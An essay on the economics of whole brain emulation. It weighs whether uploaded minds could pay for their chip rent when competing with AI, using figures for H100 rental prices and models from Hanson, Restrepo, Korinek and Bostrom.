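In the last row, an hour of the uploaded mind's work now costs less than the $200 a professional charges. But AI does the same work for a cent, so neither the uploaded mind nor the professional can charge $200.

Shrinking the mind helps more than cheap chips do, because it changes *G* without changing *a*. Even so, the 15-chip lawyer costs $30 an hour at human speed, while the competing AI costs $1. To match the AI's cost for this kind of work, the lawyer would have to run on half a chip.

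AI companies face the same pressure that Hanson described for uploads. When AI can first do a $200 job in half a chip-hour, each chip can earn $400 an hour at the old price. Companies then run more copies, which lowers the price of the work and raises the rent on chips until a chip earns only what it costs to rent. In the meantime, uploads would have to pay the higher rent. If it reached $400 an hour per chip, an hour of an upload's experience would cost $2.8 million.

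Actual rents are far below $400. One likely reason is that AI cannot yet replace a professional entirely, even if it can do many of the tasks. People also have to check its work, and competition has probably lowered the price of the tasks it does well.

The cancellation depends on competition between AI companies. If one company had the only capable model, it could charge far more than it spent on hardware. Uploads could undercut the company only if it charged more than $14,000 for an hour of work, and living professionals would undercut it at a much lower price.

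### Separate machines and human-only work

Rent cancels out of the comparison between uploads and AI only if both use the same hardware. Suppose uploads run on specialised machines that are useless to AI companies. The rent on AI chips would still set the price of the work, but uploads would no longer pay that rent. Expensive AI chips would then help uploads, because AI companies would have to charge more.

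With AI working at $1 an hour, the specialised machines would have to provide an hour of experience for less than $1, including power. A dollar buys 20 kilowatt-hours at 5 cents each. On H100s at full power, an hour of experience uses about 4,900 kilowatt-hours, so the specialised machines would have to use less than a two-hundredth of that even if electricity were their only cost. If AI companies paid much more for their chips, manufacturers would switch memory and factory capacity to those chips, and uploads' machines would become more expensive too.

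Rent also matters again if AI cannot do the job at all. The price of the work then depends on how much customers want it. To cover its rent, the uploaded mind must do work worth $14,000 an hour at $2 per chip-hour, or $1,400 an hour at 20 cents. Cheaper chips would help the uploaded mind in this case, because no AI would be using them to offer the same service for less.

But living people can do most of the work that requires a human mind, and they don't need any chips. To earn $14,000 an hour, an upload would have to offer something that neither AI nor a living person could, such as the memories of someone who had died. Better AI would raise the upload's rent if it made each chip more valuable, but it might also make customers rich enough to afford the upload.

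The next table starts from a rent of $2 per chip-hour and 7,000 chip-hours per hour of experience, and shows which changes would let an uploaded mind live on its wages.

| Changed assumption | Could the mind live on its wages? |
|---|---|
| Chips become a hundred times cheaper | No, because AI's costs fall just as much |
| The mind needs only 15 chips at human speed | No, because it costs $30 an hour and AI costs $1 |
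| The mind needs less than half a chip at human speed | Yes |
| AI needs more than 7,000 chip-hours for an hour's work | Yes |
| Uploaded minds have separate hardware | Yes, if an hour of experience costs less than $1 |
| Only an uploaded mind can do the work | Yes, if an hour of it is worth at least $14,000 |

### Would comparative advantage protect uploads?

Economists usually answer the fear that a stronger producer will leave a weaker one with nothing to do by pointing to comparative advantage. In David Ricardo's example, Portugal makes both wine and cloth with less labour than England, yet both countries gain if Portugal concentrates on wine and England on cloth, because England gives up less wine to make cloth than Portugal does. By the same reasoning, uploads could specialise in the work where AI's advantage was smallest and trade with AI for the rest.

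Suppose AI needs half a chip-hour to do the programming a person does in an hour, and 10 chip-hours to do the counselling a person does in an hour. To provide one more hour of counselling, AI gives up 20 hours of programming and a person gives up one. The person should therefore work as a counsellor and buy software from AI.

The argument works for a *living* counsellor. AI counselling costs $20 an hour when the hardware rent is $2, so the counsellor can charge almost $20 and buy nearly 20 hours of programming. That is far better than writing the software alone, although a $20 fee might still be a large pay cut.

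An uploaded counsellor, like a living one, can charge almost $20 an hour, but it must pay $14,000 in rent for the hardware it uses in that hour. The same 7,000 chip-hours could provide 700 hours of AI counselling. The upload still has a comparative advantage in counselling, as the living person does, but the hardware's owner can get more counselling by replacing the upload with AI.

Ricardo's example takes each country's population as given. Portugal cannot turn English workers into Portuguese ones, so the only choice is what the English should make. No one can reuse a living brain to run AI either, but an upload's chips can run AI instead of the upload, so the first choice is whether to run the upload at all. Trade makes the best use of existing workers, but it does not guarantee that their work covers the cost of keeping them.

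Farm horses are a historical example of the same point. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, notes that people and horses lived in symbiosis for centuries, until tractors made horses useless in agriculture and the American horse population collapsed. Horses presumably always had a comparative advantage over tractors in some task, but they needed feed and pasture, and farmers could use the land for something else.

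### Wages measured in computation

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages in an economy where computers could do all valuable work. Either human labour or computation can complete any task in the model, and replacing one hour of human work at a given task takes α units of computation. Restrepo assumes that developers eventually find a way to do every task with a finite amount of computation, and that the total amount of computation grows without limit.

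Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which does not. Energy production, science and logistics are possible bottlenecks, while arts and crafts or hospitality may be supplementary. He bases his own answer to the comparative-advantage argument on this distinction. If only people did some of the bottleneck tasks, output from those tasks would stay flat and hold back growth while computers produced more and more of everything else. Some computation would therefore go to those tasks as well. In Ricardo's two-good model of trade, AI is like a country so large that it produces both goods and sets their relative price.

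If all work is a bottleneck and everyone has the same skill, total output in the long run is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + α*L*)

Here *Q* is the amount of computation, *L* is hours of human work and *A* is the output from one unit of computation. People and computers now add to total output instead of multiplying each other's output. An hour of human work adds as much as α units of computation, so its wage is *A* × α. Work stays valuable because it frees computers for other uses, but the wage stops growing with the economy. As *Q* increases, workers' share of income falls towards zero and almost all income goes to the owners of computers.

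A worker with a choice of tasks would pick the one that takes the most computation to replace. At $2 per chip-hour, half a chip-hour of computation is worth only $1, but a person could probably find a task at which AI was less efficient. Restrepo roughly gauges how much computation a person is worth from estimates that the human brain performs 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second. That is about 1 to 1,000 H100s at their theoretical peak, so a person would earn between $2 and $2,000 an hour. Even $2,000 an hour would cover only a seventh of the cost of an uploaded mind's hardware.

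Restrepo's workers use no computation themselves. Adding uploaded workers means subtracting the hardware they occupy, and if *L* now counts hours of uploaded work, output becomes

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + (α − *G*/*s*)*L*)

In this model, a living worker always adds to output, but an uploaded worker does so only if α is greater than *G*/*s*, the same break-even condition as before. If an hour of work takes AI half a chip-hour and an upload 7,000, each hour of uploaded work costs the economy about $14,000 in lost AI output. At those figures, running uploaded workers lowers total output, though uploaded people may have excellent other reasons to go on living.

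One of Restrepo's more reassuring results also fails for uploads. He shows that workers' total wages cannot end up lower than they were before AI, because otherwise a group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they did before. Restrepo accepts that this argument fails if the group needs other scarce resources, because it would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Living workers would need land and energy, and uploads would also need the chips they run on, which are what AI companies want most.

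Uploads cannot afford to work for the wages paid by the work Restrepo calls supplementary, even though people may always do some of it. He finds that this work pays less than it would cost to automate, since otherwise somebody would automate it. People keep these jobs because enough of them are willing to work for such low pay.

The model's weakest assumption is that enough computation can replace any kind of work. Restrepo defends it with the example of an AI therapist that is always available, knows its patient perfectly and never gets tired. He doubts that many people would insist on a human. If some did, no amount of computation could replace the human for those customers, and α would be infinite for them. Uploads could then charge whatever these customers were willing to pay, though they would have to compete with living therapists.

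### Who owns the scarce resources?

Restrepo's model predicts workers' wages but not whether they can live on them. Korinek's models add the cost of staying alive. In these models, people and machines both use up resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply labour in return. In the United States in 2018, human consumption made up 68 percent of domestic spending, and investment, which Korinek counts as the machines' consumption, made up 18 percent.

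The simplest version, in Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, has human labour, machine labour and one resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. A person does *A*ₕ units of work and needs *s*ₕ units of goods to survive, while a machine does *A*ₘ and needs *s*ₘ. If people own everything, they benefit from having machines once

(1 − α) × *A*ₘ/*s*ₘ ≥ *A*ₕ/*s*ₕ

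In this formula, α is the share of output that goes to the owners of the fixed resource, not Restrepo's α. The result depends on how much work each side does relative to its upkeep. If we substitute uploads for people and chip-hours for goods, an upload does 1/7,000 of an hour of work per chip-hour and AI does two hours. AI passes the test easily, even if the owners of land and energy take 90 percent of output.

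In that case, the economy in Korinek's model can support more people with machines than without them. The machines earn only their own upkeep, and the owners of the fixed resource collect the rest. Uploads who owned power plants and the land under data centres could therefore gain a great deal from AI, while uploads who lived on wages would lose. The owners would rent most of that property to AI companies and spend the income on their own hardware.

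If machines keep getting more productive, Korinek finds that human wages and the human population both fall towards zero, with three exceptions:

- People keep all the property, and machines never own anything beyond their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for the scarce resources that go into the goods people need.
- Machines cannot do without something that only human labour can produce.

The second exception gives living people some protection because AI has no use for food, though it may want the land and energy used to produce it. It does not protect uploads on general-purpose hardware, because they need exactly what AI needs. These uploads would have to rely on one of the other two exceptions or get hardware of their own.

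Uploaded people who own their hardware might not keep it. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018), machines can accumulate resources under ordinary market rules because they are more productive or more patient than people. An uploaded person who spends all their income on staying alive has nothing to reinvest, while an AI, or the company running it, can use its profits to buy more chips and power plants.

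Korinek argues that AI companies would not depend on people having money to spend. Machines can supply each other with chips, power and repairs, so the economy could keep running without human customers. Moravec's market in cyberspace worked in much the same way.

### Scarce chips and new supply

In mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals cost $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Another measure of the rental price was $2.95 by 28 November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). At that price, 20,000 chips cost $59,000 an hour, or $517 million a year. The cheapest hour of an upload's experience costs about $21,000.

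Old hardware does not become cheap while AI companies are short of new hardware, so an uploaded person could not count on living on chips that those companies had finished with. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, so it would normally be getting cheaper. But the South Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported in September that its rent had risen 22 percent in a month to $3.28, apparently because companies that could not get enough newer chips were renting old ones instead. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes an earlier rise of 40 percent, when demand for Anthropic's models and for open models led to a run on chips.

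Chips with more memory were especially expensive. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of faster memory instead of 80, and it cost $6.88 an hour in late November, more than twice as much. Memory is also the resource an uploaded mind needs most. The newer B300 has 288 gigabytes, so about 5,600 of them could hold as much data as 20,000 H100s. At $10.85 an hour each, they would cost roughly $60,000 an hour in total, so using them instead of H100s would save nothing.

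There were also signs of a surplus. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden oversupply after years of seemingly insatiable demand. In the last full week of November, the price of the B300 fell 5.7 percent, while that of the H200 rose 14.7 percent. EconoTimes suggests that traders may have expected more B300s to become available. A few weeks of prices can't show whether the shortage is ending, but uploads would need a much bigger fall than any of these. Even if the price of an H100 halved, an uploaded mind would still pay almost $30,000 an hour.

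A longer glut could push rents down towards the cost of building and running data centres. New Carlisle cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. Spread over five years of constant use, that is $1.14 an hour, or around $1.20 with electricity, before staff and interest. At $1.20, the cheapest hour of experience would cost $8,400. In a severe glut, owners might temporarily accept less, because renting out a chip for anything above its running costs is better than leaving it idle. They would also stop ordering new chips, and the glut would shrink as old ones wore out.

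Better technology could bring rents down much further. If the cost of equivalent hardware halved every two years, an uploaded mind could live on $200 an hour after about 13 years, assuming power costs fell as fast. Memory has improved more slowly than processing speed, so this would probably take longer. By then, AI would do the same work for about a cent and a half an hour.

In Restrepo's model, the same thing happens step by step. When computation is scarce, the economy first automates the tasks that need the least computation. As the supply of chips grows, the value of each unit of computation falls. While computers take over one of a worker's tasks, the worker's wage falls at the same rate, so an upload's wage and the rent on its hardware would fall together.

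The outcome is more abrupt when chips are plentiful and developers are still working out how to automate a task. People who can do the task earn extra because nothing can yet replace them. When AI learns to do the last task open to people with a particular skill, their wage drops at once to the cost of the computation that replaces them. A living specialist could then look for cheaper housing, but an uploaded one whose rent is $59,000 an hour might have to stop running the same day.

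Cheaper chips would help uploaded people who did not depend on wages. At $2.95 per chip-hour, keeping one person running indefinitely would take a fortune of about $10 billion, earning 5 percent a year after inflation. If rents fell to a tenth of that, $1 billion would be enough. Someone living on investments would only have to pay the rent, even though AI would still get far more work out of the same chips.

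## Which work could uploaded minds keep?

Uploaded minds could probably keep only work for which a customer wants one particular person and will pay thousands of dollars an hour. Robin Hanson expected them to keep far more, and argued in several essays that they would still be running organisations long after other software had taken over the details, because evolution had suited human minds to that kind of work. If he is right, AI would use more hardware than an uploaded mind on some valuable tasks, and an upload could pay for its hardware by doing them.

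### Hanson's case for brain software

In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson argues that computers have been taking over work from people partly because chips improve quickly and brains do not. An uploaded mind would also run on chips, so it would gain from every improvement in them. Hanson concludes that competition between uploads and AI would then depend on which software was better at each task.

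Hanson thinks brain software would often be better because it evolved in limited space. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, he points out that a brain cannot store a new program without tissue to run it, and tissue takes up room and burns energy. Adding an ability meant growing more brain, deleting something old, or reorganising existing parts so that one general mechanism did several jobs. Over millions of years this produced software that is well organised and very general, but so tangled that no piece does much alone.

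Programmers have far more memory to fill. They usually open a blank file and write new code. They keep it modular by dividing it into parts with few connections, so that changing one part does not break the others. They put much less effort into finding the best overall organisation.

Written code also "rots". Each change makes the next one harder, until rewriting the program costs less than repairing it. People become less flexible with age, but Hanson sees little decay in the older brain systems they use to learn.

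From this, Hanson infers which tasks would go to brains and which to written code. A brain has to use all of itself even to add up a column of figures, so written code is cheaper for small, self-contained tasks. It also suits tasks that change so often that somebody would have to rewrite the code anyway. Brains have the advantage in stable, broad tasks that depend on many other tasks. Most organisations put such tasks near the top, so he expects brains to "manage big pictures, while artificial code manages details". Each kind of software also works most easily with its own kind, so brains are hard to replace where they already do most of the connected tasks.

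Hanson also predicted that programs written by other programs, which he calls "code-cubed", would be even more modular, worse organised and quicker to rot. His example is the compiler, which translates a programmer's text into instructions for a chip. When the text changes, programmers run the compiler again and throw away its old output instead of editing it. One reader replied that programmers treat code generated from a database layout the same way.

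In a later post, Hanson argued that ems would soon be much cheaper than people and would take back many of the jobs that people had recently lost to computers. They might then keep those jobs for a long time, because mental work is very varied. A new technology that is better nearly everywhere replaces the old one almost completely, as air conditioning has in hot, rich places. But wood is still widely used alongside steel, because people need materials for many different purposes.

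This made him much more confident in *The Age of Em*. The book had given its analysis at least a 5 percent chance of being a useful guide to the future. He raised that to 80 percent and offered to bet on it at even odds. He would consider the book relevant even if ems earned only 10 percent of world income. But his claim applies only once an em costs no more than the median human worker, which is a very long way off on 2026 hardware.

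### Would sharing hardware make the contest equal?

At present, moving a mind to chips would multiply its power use by about 700,000. The brain suits the software it runs extremely well and nobody has to rent it, though Hanson describes people as stuck with old biological hardware.

One cause is a difference between brains and computers that Hanson himself lists. A synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it, but a graphics chip separates memory from processing, which is why it takes so long to fetch synapse data. AI developers can design their networks to suit the chips, while an emulation has to keep the brain's design. Hanson accepts that familiar software benefits from the years people have spent fitting it to familiar hardware, and the first uploads would probably have to use that hardware.

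The prediction that uploads would win back jobs from AI fails because uploads cost so much to run. If people have already lost a job to AI, AI presumably does it for less than they charged, and an upload that costs $14,000 an hour would have to do it for even less than the AI.

Even on Hanson's assumptions, ems might not keep their work for long in calendar time. *Researcher Returns Diminish* considers a case in which ordinary AI is three centuries from human level at today's pace, or 20 doublings of the world economy. If ems arrived halfway, AI would need ten more doublings, which would take ten months if the economy doubled every month. Hanson thinks this is long enough to be worth studying, because fast ems would live through at least ten centuries in that time. By contrast, an upload running at nearly three times human speed would live through less than two and a half years.

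### Where trained networks fit

Hanson contrasts brains with code that people write, and today's AI is neither. To make a language model, programmers write a program that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the network predicts text well, but nobody writes the rules that the network ends up using. Hanson's essay mentions that statistical analysis of large datasets produces "a few parts" of artificial code, and code produced this way has since become the main competitor to brains.

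Hanson's theory even gives a reason to expect trained networks to do well. He thinks a shortage of space made brains so well organised, and trained networks have a similar constraint. A network normally has a fixed size while it trains, so developers cannot add space for each new skill. All its skills have to share the same numbers, which favours mechanisms that serve many purposes. The comparison is loose, because developers can make the next network larger if they can afford it, but it suggests that other software can be well integrated too.

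Trained networks have turned out to be general. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas AI models in the Epoch Capabilities Index are each scored on a mixture of more than 40 tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists milestones behind the rising scores, including AI passing the bar exam in March 2023 and systems based on language models reaching silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and gold a year later.

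Hanson's theory fits better with the work that AI still cannot do, such as the office tasks that Epoch AI found no model could do adequately. Office work often depends on what colleagues have decided and how one task affects the next, and Hanson assigns such tangled work to brains. But living people already do this work for far less than $14,000 an hour. Uploads would also arrive after AI that can do most human work, so less of this work would probably be left.

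Slow decay is also less valuable than it was when Hanson wrote. Replacing a large hand-written program can take years of skilled labour, so a system that lasts saves a great deal. A new language model takes mostly chips to produce. Because every customer can then use it, an AI company can keep replacing outdated models and still spend very little per hour of work.

The prediction about code-cubed is harder to judge. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. At Cognition, which sells an AI programmer called Devin, engineers no longer write code, according to an interview on investor Joe Lonsdale's website. If Hanson is right, these companies are accumulating programs that will decay faster than hand-written ones. But he was thinking of tools like compilers, which follow fixed rules. He expected a large, well-integrated brain to write coherent code, and a large, well-integrated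 network might do so for the same reason. A fair test would compare how long AI-written and human-written programs last before somebody replaces them. Faster decay would also matter less if AI could rewrite the programs cheaply.

Hanson's confidence depended on nobody "inventing" general AI. He called it crazy to expect one team to find a few insights and suddenly beat everyone else at nearly all mental work, because computer science had seldom advanced in such large jumps. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that science progresses by finding better explanations and need not resemble its past. So far Hanson has been right that no single team would leave the others behind. But he expected general ability to come from slowly collecting many specific tools, and instead one method improved at many tasks together. Hanson himself says that a technology with a simple common core tends to displace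 its rivals.

Some of his readers came closer. In August 2017 Hanson asked his Twitter followers what most software in the distant future would be like, and which would win if the only choices were brain-like software and the kind people write now. Only a quarter expected brain-like software to lose badly to the familiar kind, but most expected entirely new kinds to appear and win. Hanson attributed this to a general belief in change, since the reasons people gave did not explain why a new kind would beat existing software. An informal poll of one economist's followers is weak evidence, but the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, did appear that same year.

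Hanson still holds the theory despite the arrival of language models. In a podcast with Damien Filiatrault, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), he repeated that software systems rot and that "in the end we usually just throw them away". In a later interview, Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, about ten years after the book came out, he said that ems were "not obviously" the first kind of AI to expect, but still had a "substantial chance" of being the first to reach human level. He also said that language models still leave "a vast space of what they could become". He now expects the age of ems to come later than he had hoped, but he blames falling birth rates and a loss of cultural variety, which he thinks will slow innovation. He does not explain in any of these remarks why a trained network should be worse than a brain at broad, tangled work.

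### The case against copying a brain

The 2026 memo treats the brain's physical limits as a weakness. Evolution could use only learning methods that work with chemistry and nerve fibres. Much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with abstract thought, and the memo argues that the brain has more adjustable connections than its experience can use well. An uploaded mind inherits all of this, whereas AI developers can train a network for the task at hand.

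Hanson and the memo could both be partly right. A shortage of space may well have made the brain an efficient design for neurons, which are slow and easily damaged. Hanson suggests that the brain survives local damage partly because it has spare connections. A data centre can protect a program with a backup, but an uploaded person would still need memory for every spare synapse.

Hanson and Rafal Smigrodzki argued on a mailing list about whether engineers could tidy up the brain's design. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, compared the brain to tangled "spaghetti" code whose readable version is missing. He thought it would be very hard to extract a cleaner, generic mind from it. Smigrodzki replied that brains are modular and organise themselves from a small number of principles. He cited experiments in which a few hundred electrodes and some software bypassed the cerebellum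 and still moved a limb. Hanson answered that one such case did not show that brains are more modular than most software.

Either answer is bad for uploaded workers. If Hanson is right, engineers cannot make uploads much more efficient, so uploads stay expensive. If Smigrodzki is right, engineers could learn the principles and build efficient minds without copying anyone, and those minds would also compete with uploads.

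Employers could also be selective about whom they copied. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib (2016), expected little practical difference between ems and other AI, because people would choose robot-like humans to emulate. Employers could find the most diligent programmer alive, but emulating that programmer's brain would take as many chips as emulating anyone else's. Choosing robot-like people would also mean getting less of the warmth or eccentricity that might make a customer want a human.

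### Work that needs a human mind

Many people expect some jobs to stay human whatever AI can do. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* argues that such jobs would survive even if AI outperformed people at all mental and physical work. Cowen, in *Human life in a post-AGI world*, also expects many jobs to still require humans. Slow Boring's *Will AI take your job?* is less hopeful. It grants that, by definition, no robot can replace the footballer Lionel Messi, but points out that very few people are superstars or have jobs that the rules reserve for humans.

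An uploaded person gains from any of this only if a living person would not do just as well. An uploaded Messi would no longer have the body that people paid to watch. An uploaded chess player would lose less. Audiences still follow human chess champions although programs beat them easily, but they might feel differently about an uploaded champion, who would also be a program.

The memo names four things that could set an upload apart from other AI. An upload is a specific person with that person's expertise, it has human values, its abilities have known limits, and people might trust it for social or political reasons. The memo gives little weight to the known limits, because engineers could more easily build limits into an AI.

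**A particular person's judgement** is the easiest to price. Suppose a company's founder has died and the board wants to consult the upload for an hour a week. Each hour of experience would occupy 20,000 chips for about 21 minutes and cost $14,000, or about $21,000 at the rents of late November 2026. The yearly cost would be between $730,000 and $1.1 million, which a large company could afford. The upload would run only during these meetings, so catching up on the business would cost extra, at $112,000 or more for eight hours of reading.

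The board could instead use a language model trained on the founder's letters and recorded meetings, which would often produce the same answer as the upload for a few cents. The upload would be worth the extra cost only on matters the founder had never written or spoken about, and only if the copy was accurate. According to the memo, the first uploads might be "effectively drunk or insane". Subtler faults would be hard to notice, because nobody could ask the original founder to check the answers.

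**Trust.** Some people hope to put uploads of trusted individuals in charge of important decisions, including the oversight of AI. The memo argues that an upload would probably not deserve more trust than an AI, because researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model and will have put far more work into designing and testing it. It adds that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might change under the strain of such a strange existence. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* suggests instead that uploads could be easier to interpret than other human-level AI, because people have so much experience understanding human minds.

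That experience would be useful, but it comes from dealing with people who can't be copied, paused or restarted. Living people with AI tools are just as familiar and cost far less. Uploads would have an advantage if the world needed many copies of a few trusted people. But all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 uploads, which is fewer than the staff of many government departments.

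**Legal standing** would help uploads in jobs that the law reserves for humans, such as signing certain documents or sitting on a jury. An upload could take such a job only if the courts counted it as human, and even then a living person could do the same job without renting chips. The memo makes a similar point about political legitimacy, arguing that there is little to gain from adding expensive uploads to oversight bodies when living people are available.

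**Companionship.** Families might pay to talk to a parent who had died. At $14,000 an hour, a family could perhaps afford one hour a year. A distilled emulation would cost less and might sound much the same. Some families would accept that, but others would want their parent to actually have the conversation and remember it the next year, which would require a faithful upload. Living friends and relatives usually offer their company for free, so this work too depends on families wanting one particular person.

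Researchers might study an upload for **evidence of human values**, using it as a working example of how a person forms moral judgements, and apply the results in designing AI. According to the memo, this would probably add little. Language models have already learned much about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people, which, unlike uploading, does not destroy the brain. One upload might also be unrepresentative, and the first would probably come too late to influence the early decisions about advanced AI.

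But an upload would allow experiments that are impossible with living people. Researchers could start the same person twice from the same saved moment, word a moral question differently each time, and know that nothing else had changed. They could also compare what the person said with the activity of every simulated neuron. A thousand hours of this would cost $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, which a large AI company could easily pay. That sum would keep one uploaded person running for about six weeks at human speed, or about two weeks at the cheapest speed.

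## What would happen to uploaded minds that could not pay?

Most uploaded people who could not pay their rent would probably end up as stored files. On 2026 hardware, storing a mind costs tens of thousands of times less than running it, while slowing it down saves almost nothing. People with some property could wake for a few hours a year. Others might delete parts of their minds to fit on fewer chips.

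### Running slower

Hanson expects ems to retire by slowing down. In his scenario, brains become less flexible with experience, so after a few subjective centuries an em can no longer compete with younger ones. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said a typical em would live through about a century in the month the economy takes to double. Once retired, an em moves to slower, cheaper hardware and lives on its savings. Hanson compares these retirees to ghosts and warns that their lives could still be short, because a slow em needs the civilisation around it to stay stable for a long stretch of calendar time.

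Alexander's *Book Review* gives the example of an em that has only $10 when a year at full speed costs $100. At a thousandth of that speed, the rent is 10 cents a year, which the em could cover forever by putting its $10 in a bond paying 1 percent. It would experience about a week every twenty years.

Slowing down makes an em's money last longer only if an em at a thousandth of the speed can rent a thousandth of the computer. If the em's whole memory has to stay powered, the $10 runs out in about five weeks, however slowly the em thinks. AI Impacts calculates that an em running since the beginning of the universe at Hanson's middle estimate of the slowest useful speed would have experienced about a year. On H100s, slowing down stops saving money once the em is down to nearly three times human speed.

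The difference is very large for an uploaded person running on 20,000 chips at $2.95 an hour each. The table shows the fortune needed to pay the bill indefinitely, assuming it earns 5 percent a year after inflation.

| How the mind runs | Yearly cost | Fortune needed |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | $517 million | $10.3 billion |
| A thousandth of human speed, if cost is proportional to speed | $517,000 | $10.3 million |
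| A thousandth of human speed, if all the memory stays powered | $517 million | $10.3 billion |

The chips would use less electricity in the last case, but at full power electricity makes up only about 1 percent of the rent.

A slow mind could move to cheaper machines, because it needs far less data per second. At the central estimate of 1.6 petabytes, it would fit in the ordinary memory of about 3,100 LineShine nodes. But the cost would fall to a thousandth only if each node rented for 2 cents an hour.

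### Waking for a few hours a year

A stored mind needs no chips, and the person would not notice the time passing. Moravec wrote that a thousand years in passive storage might seem like no time. If archive storage costs $1 per terabyte a month, roughly what cloud companies have charged for their cheapest service, storing a 1.6-petabyte mind costs about $19,000 a year. A fortune of $380,000 would cover that.

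Storage is also a better way to save money than running slowly. At a thousandth of human speed, a person experiences 8.8 hours a year. They could instead spend most of the year in storage and have those 8.8 hours all at once, at the cheapest speed, for about $180,000. Storage brings the total to $200,000 a year, which requires a fortune of $4 million. Ignoring loading time, nearly 2,900 people could take turns on one block of 20,000 chips.

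Waking briefly would also be less lonely than running at a thousandth of human speed, which is too slow to follow a conversation. Someone awake for an afternoon could talk to living friends at close to an ordinary pace. But the people sharing a block would never meet each other unless they rented a second one.

A person with too little money to keep running could be stored while their investments grew. Someone with $10 million could afford to run permanently at human speed after about 140 years, if the investments earned 5 percent and rents stayed the same. The wait would be about 18 years if the cost of equivalent hardware instead halved every two years. The person would have to trust somebody to manage the money, keep the file readable and start it again.

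People without savings would depend on charity. An hour of experience would cost about $21,000, and the same money could keep a person in storage for just over a year. A charity could help far more people by keeping them all asleep until hardware was cheaper.

### How safe is a fortune?

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considers a future in which most living humans barely get by on savings or state support. The reading guide *Superintelligence 18* calls this unlikely. It predicts that people with investments will do well, provided nobody takes their property and their population does not grow too much. But uploads could multiply very quickly by copying themselves. If an upload with $10 billion makes a copy and the two split the money, each has $5 billion and neither can afford to run full-time.

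Being slow or asleep makes theft a bigger danger. Hanson hopes that ems would leave living humans' property alone because everyone's property would depend on the same laws. Caplan objects that small risks add up when society moves fast. If each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human wealth, and a hundred generations passed in a calendar year, the chance of a seizure that year would be

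1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39 percent

Uploads on H100s could not go through generations nearly that fast, though AI might change society quickly enough to create a similar problem. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee.

### Copies that last a day

A working upload could save on hardware by never paying for time to rest, like the copies in Shulman's most productive groups. Hanson calls a copy made for one short task a "spur". It starts at the beginning of a working day and ends or retires when the day is over, though many spurs would last only about an hour. He estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever the copy learned is lost.

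Alexander imagines an employer who gives one upload a permanent holiday and makes a thousand copies of it each morning. Every copy would remember a life of leisure, although 99.9 percent of the uploads running at any moment would be at work.

For an upload that would otherwise work a third of the time, this lowers the pay it needs from $42,000 to $14,000 an hour, at $2 per chip-hour. That is still far too much to compete with AI. Alexander also describes how copies might share a retirement, in which a thousand of them pool their savings, all but one, chosen at random, disappear, and the survivor has a thousand times as much to live on. Ten thousand copies would each have to earn and save $1 million to keep one of them running at human speed.

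Hanson expects ems to think of a spur's end as something they will not remember, rather than as a death. A copy that saw it differently would still lose everything it had experienced since the split.

### Simplification and deletion

Removing half of a mind's synapses would halve its rent. But the estimate of 20,000 chips already assumes that engineers have pruned nearly half of the synapses, so further cuts would probably remove things the person would miss. Wages still would not cover the rent, because a mind would have to shrink 40,000-fold, from 20,000 chips to half a chip, to match AI on ordinary expert work.

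Simplification would help people who live off their property more. With $5 billion, someone who needed only 10,000 chips could run at human speed all year. An heir might give up a language or the memory of a decade to stay awake longer, even if they had no interest in competing for work.

Deleting a stored mind would free very little hardware beyond what storing it had already freed. It would happen mostly because nobody paid the storage bill, or because somebody wanted the person gone. Ending a running copy is less final than deleting the archive. Hanson thinks uploaded minds could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, so a restarted mind would have lost only a few minutes. If nobody ever restarts the archive, the person is no better off than if it had been deleted, but someone could still restart it as long as the file exists.

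### How an upload might stop being human

Moravec expected uploaded people to simplify themselves voluntarily to keep up with AI. They would begin with the simulated body. An upload could replace it, and the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, with a simpler program that produced about the same experience. The person would still seem to see faces and smell food, but the program would compute only the details the person noticed.

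Uploaded minds would still be slower than AI programs built for the work, so they would next buy better parts from the AIs to replace some of their own ways of thinking. Each replacement would make sense by itself, but the result would be a clear and powerful mind that, Moravec says, "could in no sense be considered any longer human". A few people might avoid this by selling art with a human flavour.

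Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) makes the argument about whole populations. Suppose uploads can copy themselves and buy ready-made modules for particular mental tasks. Those who hand over more of their thinking to efficient modules earn more and make more copies. If this continues, the economy may become a web of specialised modules with nobody conscious left in it. Bostrom calls this the "mindless outsourcers" scenario.

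In Bostrom's other scenario, the minds stay conscious but no longer enjoy themselves. He suggests that people evolved some habits, such as play, humour, art and dancing, partly to display their health and intelligence to others. If an employer can test a mind's abilities directly, the display serves no purpose, and because these habits take time, minds that only work will multiply faster. He argues only that this could happen, and that nobody should count on evolution to preserve what people value.

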